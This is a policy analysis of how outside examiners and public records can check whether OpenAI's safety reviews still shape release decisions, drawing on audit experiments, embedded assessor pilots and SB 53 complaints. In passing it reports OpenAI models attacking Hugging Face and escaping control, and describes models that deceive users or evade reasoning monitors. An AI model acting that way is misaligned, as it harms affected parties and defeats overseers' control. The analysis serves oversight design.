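One year is too short to tell whether the committee's influence will last. OpenAI spent that year under intense scrutiny, with a public trial, a restructuring that critics were watching closely and plans to sell shares to the public. A perfect record under such pressure would have been weak evidence that the committee would still be effective in its fifth year. But a serious failure of oversight happened despite the scrutiny, so it is hard to expect the same arrangement to do better once the attention fades.

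OpenAI's finance chief has told employees to expect a public share offering in 2027 or sooner. An offering would change the pressures on the committee, because the company would have many more shareholders who lose money when a release is delayed. The Foundation's control depends on its special shares, and clause 2 lets the Foundation's board, most of whose members are also directors of the company, decide whether to give them up. California would get 21 days' notice of a change of control, but the notice clause gives it no veto.

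## Choosing and paying the outside examiner, and publishing the findings

OpenAI's agreement with California does not provide for an outside examiner to check how well the Safety and Security Committee reviews models. Adding one would help only if the examiner had good reason to report bad news. If the company chooses and pays the examiner, a strict examiner may lose the next contract. The best evidence on how much this arrangement matters comes from pollution audits in India, where researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements.

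### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney. The written rules were strict. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, its teams needed new certification every two years, and it could lose the right to work if it filed a false report.

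The regulator, the auditors and the factories agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely read them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a reform in 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 of the factories to new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones.

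| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The factory paid a negotiated price | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on accuracy | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None; a lenient auditor could win more business | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

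The repeat measurements usually took place within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of factories under the old rules. Those factories' auditors did not know this could happen.

Under the old rules, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, and many of those readings were only just below it. We wouldn't expect genuine measurements to bunch there, but an auditor inventing a number would want one that passed without looking suspiciously good. An outsider can look for this bunching without knowing the true values. If an AI developer's test scores kept landing just under the level that requires stronger safeguards, that would also be worth investigating.

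The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Auditors' readings also rose, closing between 50 and 70 percent of the average gap between their readings and the colleges'. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once (15 of 34 in the second year), and the improvement remained when the researchers compared the same auditor's reports under each set. This suggests that the same firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed, rather than that honest auditors replaced dishonest ones.

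The factories then polluted less. In a survey about six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). The dirtiest factories had cleaned up the most. They also faced the harshest penalties, such as having their electricity cut off, because the regulator kept these for readings far above the limit. Accurate audits would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had never punished anyone.

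Six months is also too short to show a lasting effect. The regulator had received the last reports only a few months before the survey, and nobody measured what happened after the factories had spent several years choosing their own auditors again.

The main limitation for a designer is that the experiment tested the reforms as a package. It shows that the package worked, but not how much of the effect came from assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally or repeating their measurements. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the accuracy bonus, which began only in the second year, helped separately, but that evidence doesn't come from a randomized comparison.

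They also argue that the parts depend on each other. A generous flat fee does little if the factory can pay the auditor extra on the side and nobody checks the readings. Checks are weak if the factory still chooses the auditor, because auditors then still benefit from a reputation for leniency. A randomly assigned auditor will still skip the measurements if they cost more than the fee. This reasoning is persuasive and suggests that an authority that copies only one part shouldn't expect the full benefit.

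### Who selects the examiner

Most current designs leave the choice of auditor largely to the company. Illinois lets an AI developer choose its own auditor, and so does the European Union's Digital Services Act, which has required yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines since 2023. Its Article 37 is meant to limit the resulting conflict of interest. An auditor can't have sold related services to the platform in the previous year, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row and can't charge a fee that depends on the result.

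These rules are sensible, but Gujarat limited repeat business more strictly and its audits were still corrupt. Even if an auditor's fee doesn't depend on this year's result, the auditor can still care about being hired next year.

Meta's August 2026 settlement with 52 state, territorial and District of Columbia attorneys general over teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram gives the authorities more influence over the choice of auditor. A bipartisan committee of up to six of their offices must agree with Meta on an independent auditor, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The FTC's 2020 order likewise let Facebook pick an assessor subject to the government's approval.

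Mutual approval prevents Meta from simply hiring a friendly firm. But Meta can still reject a strict one, and a firm that wants this kind of work has a reason to avoid offending either side. To reduce the company's influence while still allowing legitimate objections, the authority could publish a list of, say, six qualified examiners. The company could strike out two, for instance because they work for a competitor, and the authority would draw one of the remaining four at random.

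Letting the authority choose alone also has risks. Root Martinez, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, thinks the concern about cronyism in choosing monitors is well founded. She also notes that authorities mostly pick lawyers and former prosecutors, even when the failure was in engineering or finance. A former prosecutor might quickly establish whether an AI developer had followed its procedures but be unable to judge whether its tests were any good, so an AI review needs a team that can do both.

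Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply large companies. Auditors reported fewer violations if they had been to the factory before, if the team had less experience or training, if everyone on it was male, and if the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit. Nobody assigned the auditors at random, so the factories may have differed in other ways, and some may have improved between visits. Still, the results fit the Gujarat experiment, and they suggest choosing examiners who have done many inspections, but few at the same company.

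That is difficult in AI, where few organisations have the necessary expertise. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four of them would work inside the company as "embedded assessors": Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, and Goodfire, which studies the models' internal workings. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on several studies, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Its staff therefore know where to look, but they also have a relationship with OpenAI to protect.

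Goodfire's work with OpenAI may well improve the models, but the public should not count it as an independent check. Its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

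The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include sections on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period normally requires people to wait some time before moving between an examiner and the company it examines. Disclosure alone would be weak protection, because a leading developer is one of the most attractive employers for the people who evaluate it. The order imposing a review could set the cooling-off period at a year or more for anyone who led an assessment.

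### Who pays

Transluce is accepting no money from OpenAI for its pilot. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Taking no fee removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Transluce still depends on OpenAI for access, and an assessor that wants further access has some of the same reasons to be lenient as one that wants another fee. The pilot lasts six weeks, and the two organisations intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, whose details they have yet to settle.

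Unpaid work also seems unlikely to sustain close examination of several large developers for years. A charity or donor can fund a pilot, but its priorities may change, as an authority's do.

A common fund would come closer to what worked in Gujarat. Every large developer would pay into it, perhaps in proportion to revenue, and the authority would use the money to pay the examiners it assigned. Charging developers is not a new idea, since New York already plans to do so to fund the office that administers its AI law. Only the authority could then drop an examiner, so it could remove one for poor work without the company being able to remove one for being critical.

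The size of the examiner's fee matters as well as who pays it. An authority that only tries to keep costs down could end up with an examiner who reads a few documents and interviews the people management suggests, which is the AI equivalent of a pollution audit without measurements. A flat fee also rewards doing as little as possible unless someone checks the work. The authority therefore needs to specify a minimum amount of testing and set a fee that covers it.

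### What the examiner may see

Meta's new auditor will have the access to staff, systems, raw data, and internal documents and communications that it needs to evaluate whether Meta is carrying out the settlement. Communications are especially valuable for recognising a hollow review. The forms may all be complete, but a message in which a manager refuses an engineer's request for another week of testing shows how the company actually made the decision.

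JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) describes the auditor's access as covering nonprivileged material, which excludes confidential communications with lawyers. This exclusion is normal in American law, but a company that has its lawyers commission its risk assessments can try to use it to keep those assessments from the auditor. An order could prevent this by requiring the company to keep its safety reviews separate from legal advice.

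OpenAI's assessors have much narrower access. After Anthropic made a similar commitment, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' reasoning, selected safety evaluations and many records of earlier tests. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

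Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

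That rule would discourage the employees an examiner most needs to hear from. Someone who thinks a manager ignored a warning is unlikely to raise it if the company will find out first. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The company also has reasonable grounds for some limits on access. Its source code and unreleased models are very valuable to competitors and foreign governments, and each additional person with access adds to the risk of a leak. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors would get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. METR may set its own priorities when it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards), within the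 access the two organisations have agreed.

The terms should let the assessors find out whether a model deceives its users or whether a monitoring system catches the deception. But they are poorly suited to finding out why OpenAI let its hacking tests continue in June 2026 despite suspicious activity, because the evidence about that decision is probably in messages between staff.

For an imposed review, the better default is to let the examiner see anything relevant unless the company can justify a refusal to the enforcer. Sensitive material can stay on the company's premises. Transluce has negotiated a useful substitute for such a right. It will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions, so any refusal will at least be public.

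### Whether the recommendations bind

Recommendations from Meta's auditor are generally not binding. But if the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta has to produce a plan to correct it, and the auditor can take concerns directly to the committee of attorneys general. The courts that approved the settlement can enforce or modify it, which should avoid another dispute like the one over the FTC's order.

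This is much milder than the bar on launches that the FTC proposed in 2023, so it gives the auditor less reason to avoid criticizing Meta. Meta will still have an incentive to argue that a weakness isn't "material", so a good agreement would define the term and let the auditor decide whether a weakness meets the definition.

Swift (2026) describes the auditor as the settlement's key means of enforcement and notes that New Mexico could not get one in the order it won against Meta earlier that month. A settlement can therefore provide stronger supervision than a court victory, because the company may accept an auditor to end the case.

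The Digital Services Act instead gives a platform a month after an audit that is not fully positive to say how it will carry out the recommendations. The platform may reject a recommendation, but it has to explain why and describe what it will do instead. This leaves the decision with people who know the product and creates a record that a regulator can use if the rejected advice turns out to have been right.

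There are good reasons not to make every recommendation compulsory. An examiner may misunderstand a system or propose a test that soon becomes outdated. An examiner who designs the company's safeguards will also have to judge their own work later. NASA had the same problem when one official held several safety roles at once.

If a company has no duty to respond, though, it can ignore good advice without saying so. When METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether someone could retrain an open model for dangerous purposes, it made 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and internal Safety Advisory Group (METR, 2025). OpenAI was free to choose which, if any, to adopt. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions.

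A designer could combine the two approaches. The company would have to answer every recommendation in writing within a month, and the examiner could mark a few as urgent. If an urgent recommendation affected a release, the company would have to hold that release back until a body with the authority to stop releases, such as OpenAI's committee, had approved the answer.

### Who checks the examiner

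No profession or regulator sets standards for corporate monitors, and Root Martinez describes the field as largely unregulated. In Gujarat, the repeat measurements served in place of such standards. At an AI company, a second examiner could provide a similar check by independently redoing a random part of the first examiner's work.

Rechecking one item in five can deter an examiner who knows the odds from making a habit of leniency, particularly if the authority can withhold future work. An examiner who glosses over one problem has a 20 percent chance of being caught. If the examiner glosses over five, the chance that at least one is rechecked is about 67 percent.

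The method works best for facts that two people can check independently, such as whether an assessment was complete before the launch, whether a test gives the same score when someone else runs it, or whether a promised safeguard is switched on. It works less well for judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of its evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it.

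A bonus for agreeing with the second examiner would be a mistake in such cases. Each examiner would try to guess what the other would write, and one who noticed something unusual would lose the bonus by reporting it. It would be better to pay for accuracy on the factual items and publish disagreements about the rest.

OpenAI's four assessors don't check each other in this way, since each has its own subject, but the subjects are closely related. METR is looking for misaligned behaviour during training, Apollo for models' attempts to subvert their safeguards, and Transluce for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. If two of them examined some of the same records without seeing each other's conclusions, OpenAI would get a repeat measurement for little extra cost.

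An examiner also needs a way to escalate disputes with the company. Transluce must first raise disagreements about access or redactions with its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to executives and the Safety and Security Committee and, if that doesn't resolve the disagreement, bring its concerns directly to the committee, which can stop a release. The committee will also receive Transluce's full findings, which gives it a source of information other than the managers it oversees.

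However, the pilot is voluntary, and no outside body can make OpenAI honour its terms. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's broader pledge. Under an imposed review, the examiner could appeal to the court or attorney general that ordered it.

### What the public learns

Monitors' reports usually stay secret. The leading American dispute concerned the bank HSBC, which accepted a monitor in 2012 as part of a deferred prosecution agreement over money laundering. A customer asked to see the monitor's report, and the trial judge ordered an edited version released. In 2017 a federal appeals court in New York reversed that order. It reasoned that the report was not a judicial document, because prosecutors, not the court, were responsible for supervising the agreement.

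The ruling was about the court's role, so it did not settle whether publication does more harm than good. But it means a designer who wants the findings to be public should write that into the agreement at the start.

The main reason to publish the examiner's findings is that enforcers lose interest. The FTC received reports on Facebook for years before Cambridge Analytica, and a wider audience might have asked sooner why the same questions kept coming up. Publication also lets other companies learn from the findings and researchers study which reviews work. Examiners might be more careful if other experts could read their reasoning.

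HSBC and the government argued that publication would make employees less willing to speak frankly and would show criminals where the bank's controls were weak. Both points apply to AI. A report on how to get around a model's safeguards could help people misuse it, and one on how a developer trains its models could help less careful competitors.

The argument about candour mostly supports keeping employees anonymous, which an examiner can do while still publishing its findings. Apollo's terms go further by barring it from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule prevents rumours from becoming findings, but it also gives the company a say over evidence from its own critics. The examiner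 could instead be allowed to publish such evidence alongside the company's reply.

Redacting a report to protect secrets can also remove most of the evidence that would convince a reader. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, particularly for a safety organisation, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking it.

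METR did get the right to say whether there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This was an improvement on its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earlier in the year. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve that post. Readers of an approved text can't easily tell what the company took out.

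Apollo and Transluce have similar rights to explain how redactions affected their conclusions, and OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove something merely because it is unfavourable. The bigger gap is in Transluce's agreement, which bars it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Experimental models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and if Transluce found a similar danger in an unreleased model, the committee would learn of it but the public would not. Apollo, however, plans a public report that covers internal use.

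Meta's settlement is a compromise in which the states get the full reports and the public gets summaries of the findings. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that independent verification was important, but that the public was unlikely to see the actual data because the states would apparently have to keep the reports confidential.

A public summary can be enough, but the examiner should write it, not the company. Protiviti's 2021 report, for example, found the foundations of Facebook's privacy programme in place but called for much more work. A company summarising that report could truthfully mention only the foundations. The company should be able to ask only for the removal of specific secrets, and the enforcer would see the full text and settle any disagreement about what counts as a secret.

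Requiring the same few figures in every summary would let readers compare one year with the next, which is difficult when each report covers different subjects in different words. The figures could include how many releases the examiner checked, how many of them the review had delayed or changed, and how many recommendations the company had rejected, none of which would reveal how a model works.

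Another compromise is to delay publication. In its principles for outside assessors, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is common practice for security flaws, where early publication would help attackers. But the delay needs a deadline, perhaps 90 days, with the enforcer's permission required for anything longer. It also shouldn't apply to findings that nobody can exploit, such as a company having too few reviewers, because the public has no reason to wait for them.

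## Checking public records for signs that a review no longer affects decisions

Most outsiders will never see an examiner's full report, so they have to judge a review from what the company, its regulators and the press have published. A journalist, an investor or an attorney general's office can use the missing documents, weakened promises and departing reviewers found in these records to work out which decisions to ask about. The records rarely prove that a review has stopped changing decisions.

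### Matching releases to the documents they required

A check of public records can start with a list of duties from the order, the statute and any safety framework that the company is legally bound to follow. For each duty, the list should show who has to act, by when, and whether the result must be public. The exact wording matters because a company has promised outside tests only if it says it "will" commission them, not that it "may", and "where appropriate" lets the company decide whether it has a duty.

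The list should also note what the duty leaves out. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which an outsider could easily mistake for a breach of that law.

The next step is to list the company's releases and incidents using sources other than its safety pages, such as product announcements, developer documentation and news reports, because a release that skipped its review might never appear in the company's safety reports. The list should include anything labelled a preview or an update.

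Outsiders can then match each release to the document it required, and record the dates on which the company completed the document, published it and launched the product. An assessment completed after the launch can't have influenced the decision to launch. They should also save a copy of every page, because the company can edit it later.

Comparing successive versions of the framework line by line can reveal higher thresholds, narrower definitions and changes from "will" to "may". Automated trackers help, but they also raise false alarms. For example, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that records changes to companies' policy pages, detected a change to the web page for one of OpenAI's frameworks on 4 September 2026. The change was in the links to related articles, where a safety overview of OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had replaced an article about the Hugging Face incident.

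Staff pages, job advertisements and news reports give a rough picture of how many reviewers a company has, how senior they are and who has left. Outside observers can compare the number of reviewers with their workload. If a company goes from 20 reviewers and 5 releases a year to 15 reviewers and 15 releases, it has lost a quarter of its reviewers, but the number of releases per reviewer has quadrupled.

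Finally, an outsider should count the releases that the review delayed, changed or stopped. They should record "yes", "no" or "can't tell" for every item on the list. "Can't tell" will often be the most common answer, and an outsider who records it as "no" will accuse companies of breaches that may not have happened.

### The missing audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how large the "can't tell" group can be. Since July 2023 the city has barred employers from using certain automated tools to hire or promote people unless an independent auditor has tested the tools for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool.

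For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit results from 18 and the required notices from 13. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools do. So an employer without a posted audit might be breaking the law, might give the software only a minor role, or might not use any. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because the absence of an audit doesn't show whether the employer complied.

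The compliance rate implied by the 18 posted audits depends on how many of the 391 employers used a tool covered by the law. If 5 percent did, about 20 owed an audit and nearly all of them complied, but if half did, about 195 owed one and fewer than a tenth complied.

Nearly all the audits that employers did post reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. So many good results are a reason to look closer, as were the pollution readings just under the limit in Gujarat. Employers with worse results may have stopped using the tool, which would be a success for the law, or they may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

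In December 2025 the Office of the New York State Comptroller, which audits public bodies, published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools did not reach the right department. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

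The gap between 1 and 17 shows that two careful readers of the same websites can disagree badly about what counts as a breach. When using the matching procedure, it helps to have two people classify the records separately and to publish how often they disagreed.

The state AI laws have a similar gap, because the duties they impose depend partly on how much computing power a developer used to train a model, which the developer knows and outsiders can only estimate. An order could close most of this gap by requiring every release to include a short public statement that either links to the review or explains why the release didn't need one.

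### What it means when nobody has heard of a delay

Suppose an outsider lists 20 releases and finds no sign that the review delayed any of them. If a review delays each release independently with probability *p*, the chance that it delays none of the 20 is (1 − *p*)^20. That chance is about 1 percent if the review delays 20 percent of releases, and about 36 percent if it delays 5 percent. The chance is 5 percent at a delay rate of about 14 percent, which is therefore the 95 percent upper bound on the rate.

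Twenty releases without a delay are good evidence that a review does not often delay releases, but weak evidence on whether it does so occasionally or never.

These figures assume that the outsider hears about every delay. Companies rarely announce that their reviewers held back a release, and they keep most release dates secret until launch. If only one delay in four becomes public, a review that delays 20 percent of releases appears to delay 5 percent.

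| Releases the review really delays | Chance of no delays in 20 releases | Chance that outsiders hear of none, if one delay in four becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% | 60% |
| 5% | 36% | 78% |

If only one delay in four becomes public, the upper bound on the true delay rate rises from 14 to about 56 percent, which rules out very little. That fraction is illustrative but plausible. When California sued OpenAI, the company had publicly disclosed only about a third of the loss-of-control incidents that, by the state's count, it had admitted to investigators. Without Zico Kolter's testimony about the safety committee's two delays, an outsider might have counted none.

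Comparing the number of delays over time is more useful than counting them once, but it requires many releases. Suppose a review delayed 4 of a company's first 20 releases and none of the next 20. If the review had not changed, and the four delays were equally likely to fall anywhere among the 40 releases, all four would fall in the first 20 about 5 percent of the time. Such a drop would justify asking questions, but it would be borderline evidence that the review had weakened. The comparison also works only if outsiders are equally likely to hear about a delay in both periods, and they probably become less likely to once the press loses interest in the company.

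### When a strong review refuses very little

A company can fairly object that its reviewers refuse few releases because product teams fix problems before submitting them for review. If so, a critic who judges reviewers by how many releases they refuse would underrate the best ones.

When a review rarely delays or changes a release, it may no longer affect decisions, or it may be deterring teams from submitting releases that would fail. The count alone can't distinguish these explanations, but evidence should appear when a company adopts a new rule or its models reach a new level of danger. Teams can only prepare for standards they already know, so some should then misjudge what the reviewers want, and a working review should delay or change a few releases. If no releases are delayed or changed even then, deterrence is a much less convincing explanation.

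Faults found after release are also informative. If teams really do fix problems before they submit a product, few of the faults that emerge later should be ones a competent reviewer would have caught. Some faults will get through any review, so it makes sense to look for a rising number of the same kind of fault.

Deterrence also depends on whether the reviewers can still refuse a product. A long run without refusals is less worrying when the reviewers are senior, well staffed and able to stop a launch than when the company has just broken up their team. The best evidence of deterrence would be earlier drafts and test results showing what a product team changed before submitting the product for review, but companies seldom publish these.

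### The first allegation against OpenAI under SB 53

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 with several releases in 2026. It used essentially the matching procedure, comparing what OpenAI had promised in its frameworks with what the company published about each model.

Its first complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's main safety framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project argued that this level required special safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

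OpenAI replied that these safeguards are necessary only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

The dispute is about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In that row, the column of required safeguards includes safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears one column to the left, where OpenAI describes the risk. The safeguards column alone supports the Midas Project's reading, but OpenAI's reading is possible if each safeguard is meant to address the risk beside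 it.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, looked at the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project's reading seems more natural, because a list of requirements normally applies as written. But the disputed requirement covers large-scale use inside OpenAI, and outsiders can't see when that use began or which safeguards were in place.

This is a moderate warning sign, though careless drafting is a plausible explanation. OpenAI wrote the table in April 2025, before SB 53 existed, and may not have expected lawyers to examine its columns. The timing still counts against the company, because it could have amended the framework beforehand but instead resolved the ambiguity in its own favour in the report on the model that needed the exemption. OpenAI also admits that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies.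 The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

### The missing risk tiers

The second complaint, in September 2026, covers three releases and a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published that May and designated as its official framework under SB 53. The framework lists four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. It defines tiers 1 to 3 for all of these except manipulation.

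*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not published a tier for any risk in the major models it had released since then. OpenAI said that it was confident it complied with the law and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

| Release in 2026 | Promise to check | What OpenAI published | What is missing or disputed |
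|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February | Safeguards against misalignment at High cyber capability | A safety report interpreting the rule as requiring long-range autonomy too | Whether the rule applied |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June | Assessment of loss of control and other risks, using tiers | A safety report without tiers | Tiers, including for loss of control |
| GPT-5.6, July | The same | Results under the older framework | The same |
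| GPT-6 Astra, September | The same | Results under the older framework, including Critical for cybersecurity | The same |

The missing tiers matter less than they appear to for two of the risks. OpenAI's definition of Tier 3 for cyberattacks is almost word for word its older definition of Critical, and OpenAI did announce that Astra had reached Critical. The upper tiers for biological and chemical weapons match the older levels about as closely. OpenAI had no tiers to publish for manipulation.

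Loss of control has no equivalent category in the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches Tier 2 for loss of control if it can reliably evade detection, including by systems that monitor its reasoning. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, outsiders had an obvious reason to want to know whether OpenAI thought any of them had reached that tier.

OpenAI's commitments gave it some discretion. It committed to using tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable" and described most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It promised to publish details of its assessments when a model launches, but did not specifically promise to publish the tier. It could also have assigned tiers in a confidential report to European regulators.

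A likely innocent explanation is that the staff who write the safety reports kept using the old template. This is much more plausible for the June release, which came within weeks of the new framework, than for Astra in September. The missing loss-of-control assessment is therefore a fairly strong sign that the new procedure wasn't working as written. It is weaker evidence that the review didn't affect decisions, because OpenAI may have considered the risk carefully and published nothing about it.

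By early December 2026 no authority had publicly ruled on either complaint. In February the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) mentioned that it was monitoring the industry's compliance with state law more broadly. The state's November lawsuit accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, which resembles a breach of SB 53. But the Attorney General sued under other laws and over escaped agents, so the case reveals little about how the state views the complaints over releases.

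### Comparing OpenAI's two frameworks

Since May 2026 OpenAI has had two safety frameworks, and only the newer one is its official framework under California law. When publishing the newer one, OpenAI (2026) said the older framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
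| A model reaches the highest danger level | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI doesn't deploy the model while the remaining risk is unacceptable, but has no explicit duty to halt development |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered in some cases, for the risk that a model evades oversight |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and stress tests | OpenAI "may" seek their input |
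| Safety Advisory Group | Judges whether models have crossed thresholds and whether safeguards are sufficient | Makes recommendations that inform the decision |
| Harm that counts as severe | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control |

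Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a watered-down version of the older one, citing the differences in the first four rows. That is mostly fair, but the newer framework also applies to much smaller disasters and adds the risks of manipulation and loss of control, as the last two rows show. In it, OpenAI also promises to show the Safety and Security Committee material changes and to reassess the framework at least every 12 months.

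The comparison alone is weak evidence of decline, because OpenAI did not delete the older promises when it published the newer ones. The difference may reflect legal caution. A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise only what the law requires and to keep its more ambitious plans in a document the state can't enforce.

The omissions from the enforceable framework still matter for how long the review will last. If OpenAI stopped following its rule about halting development, California would probably have no claim under SB 53 unless the company also misled the public about it. If a later version of the Preparedness Framework dropped the omitted promises too, that would be a much stronger sign that the review no longer affects decisions. Keeping a copy of the April 2025 text would let an outsider check for this.

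#### The rule about halting development

The older framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level for cybersecurity until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI had specified none when it announced in August 2026 that Astra might have reached that level.

OpenAI paused some training and testing and said it would adopt new safeguards and update the framework. On 28 August it restarted its largest training run, and in September it released Astra. When Not For Private Gain checked that month, the framework hadn't changed since April 2025, although OpenAI had said it would review the framework at least once a year.

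This record is mixed. The pause is good evidence that something still restrained OpenAI's decisions, and a working review should produce this kind of response to a new danger. But it came weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, so outsiders can't tell whether the framework or the scandal caused it. OpenAI then resumed before making the promised update to the framework.

The innocent explanation is that the safeguards were ready but the document was late. OpenAI had listed measures such as isolated test environments and tighter protection of the model. In a policy statement, it also described monitoring all of Astra's activity, including its reasoning, and requiring the model to pass an alignment evaluation before more staff could use it. If those checks worked as described, OpenAI may have fulfilled the rule's purpose without following its text. Not For Private Gain objects that a company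 that writes its standards after reaching the danger level can fit them to whatever it has already built.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, had been disbanded at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) includes a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who told Constantin that "we have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when OpenAI's reply was added to Constantin's article on 18 August.

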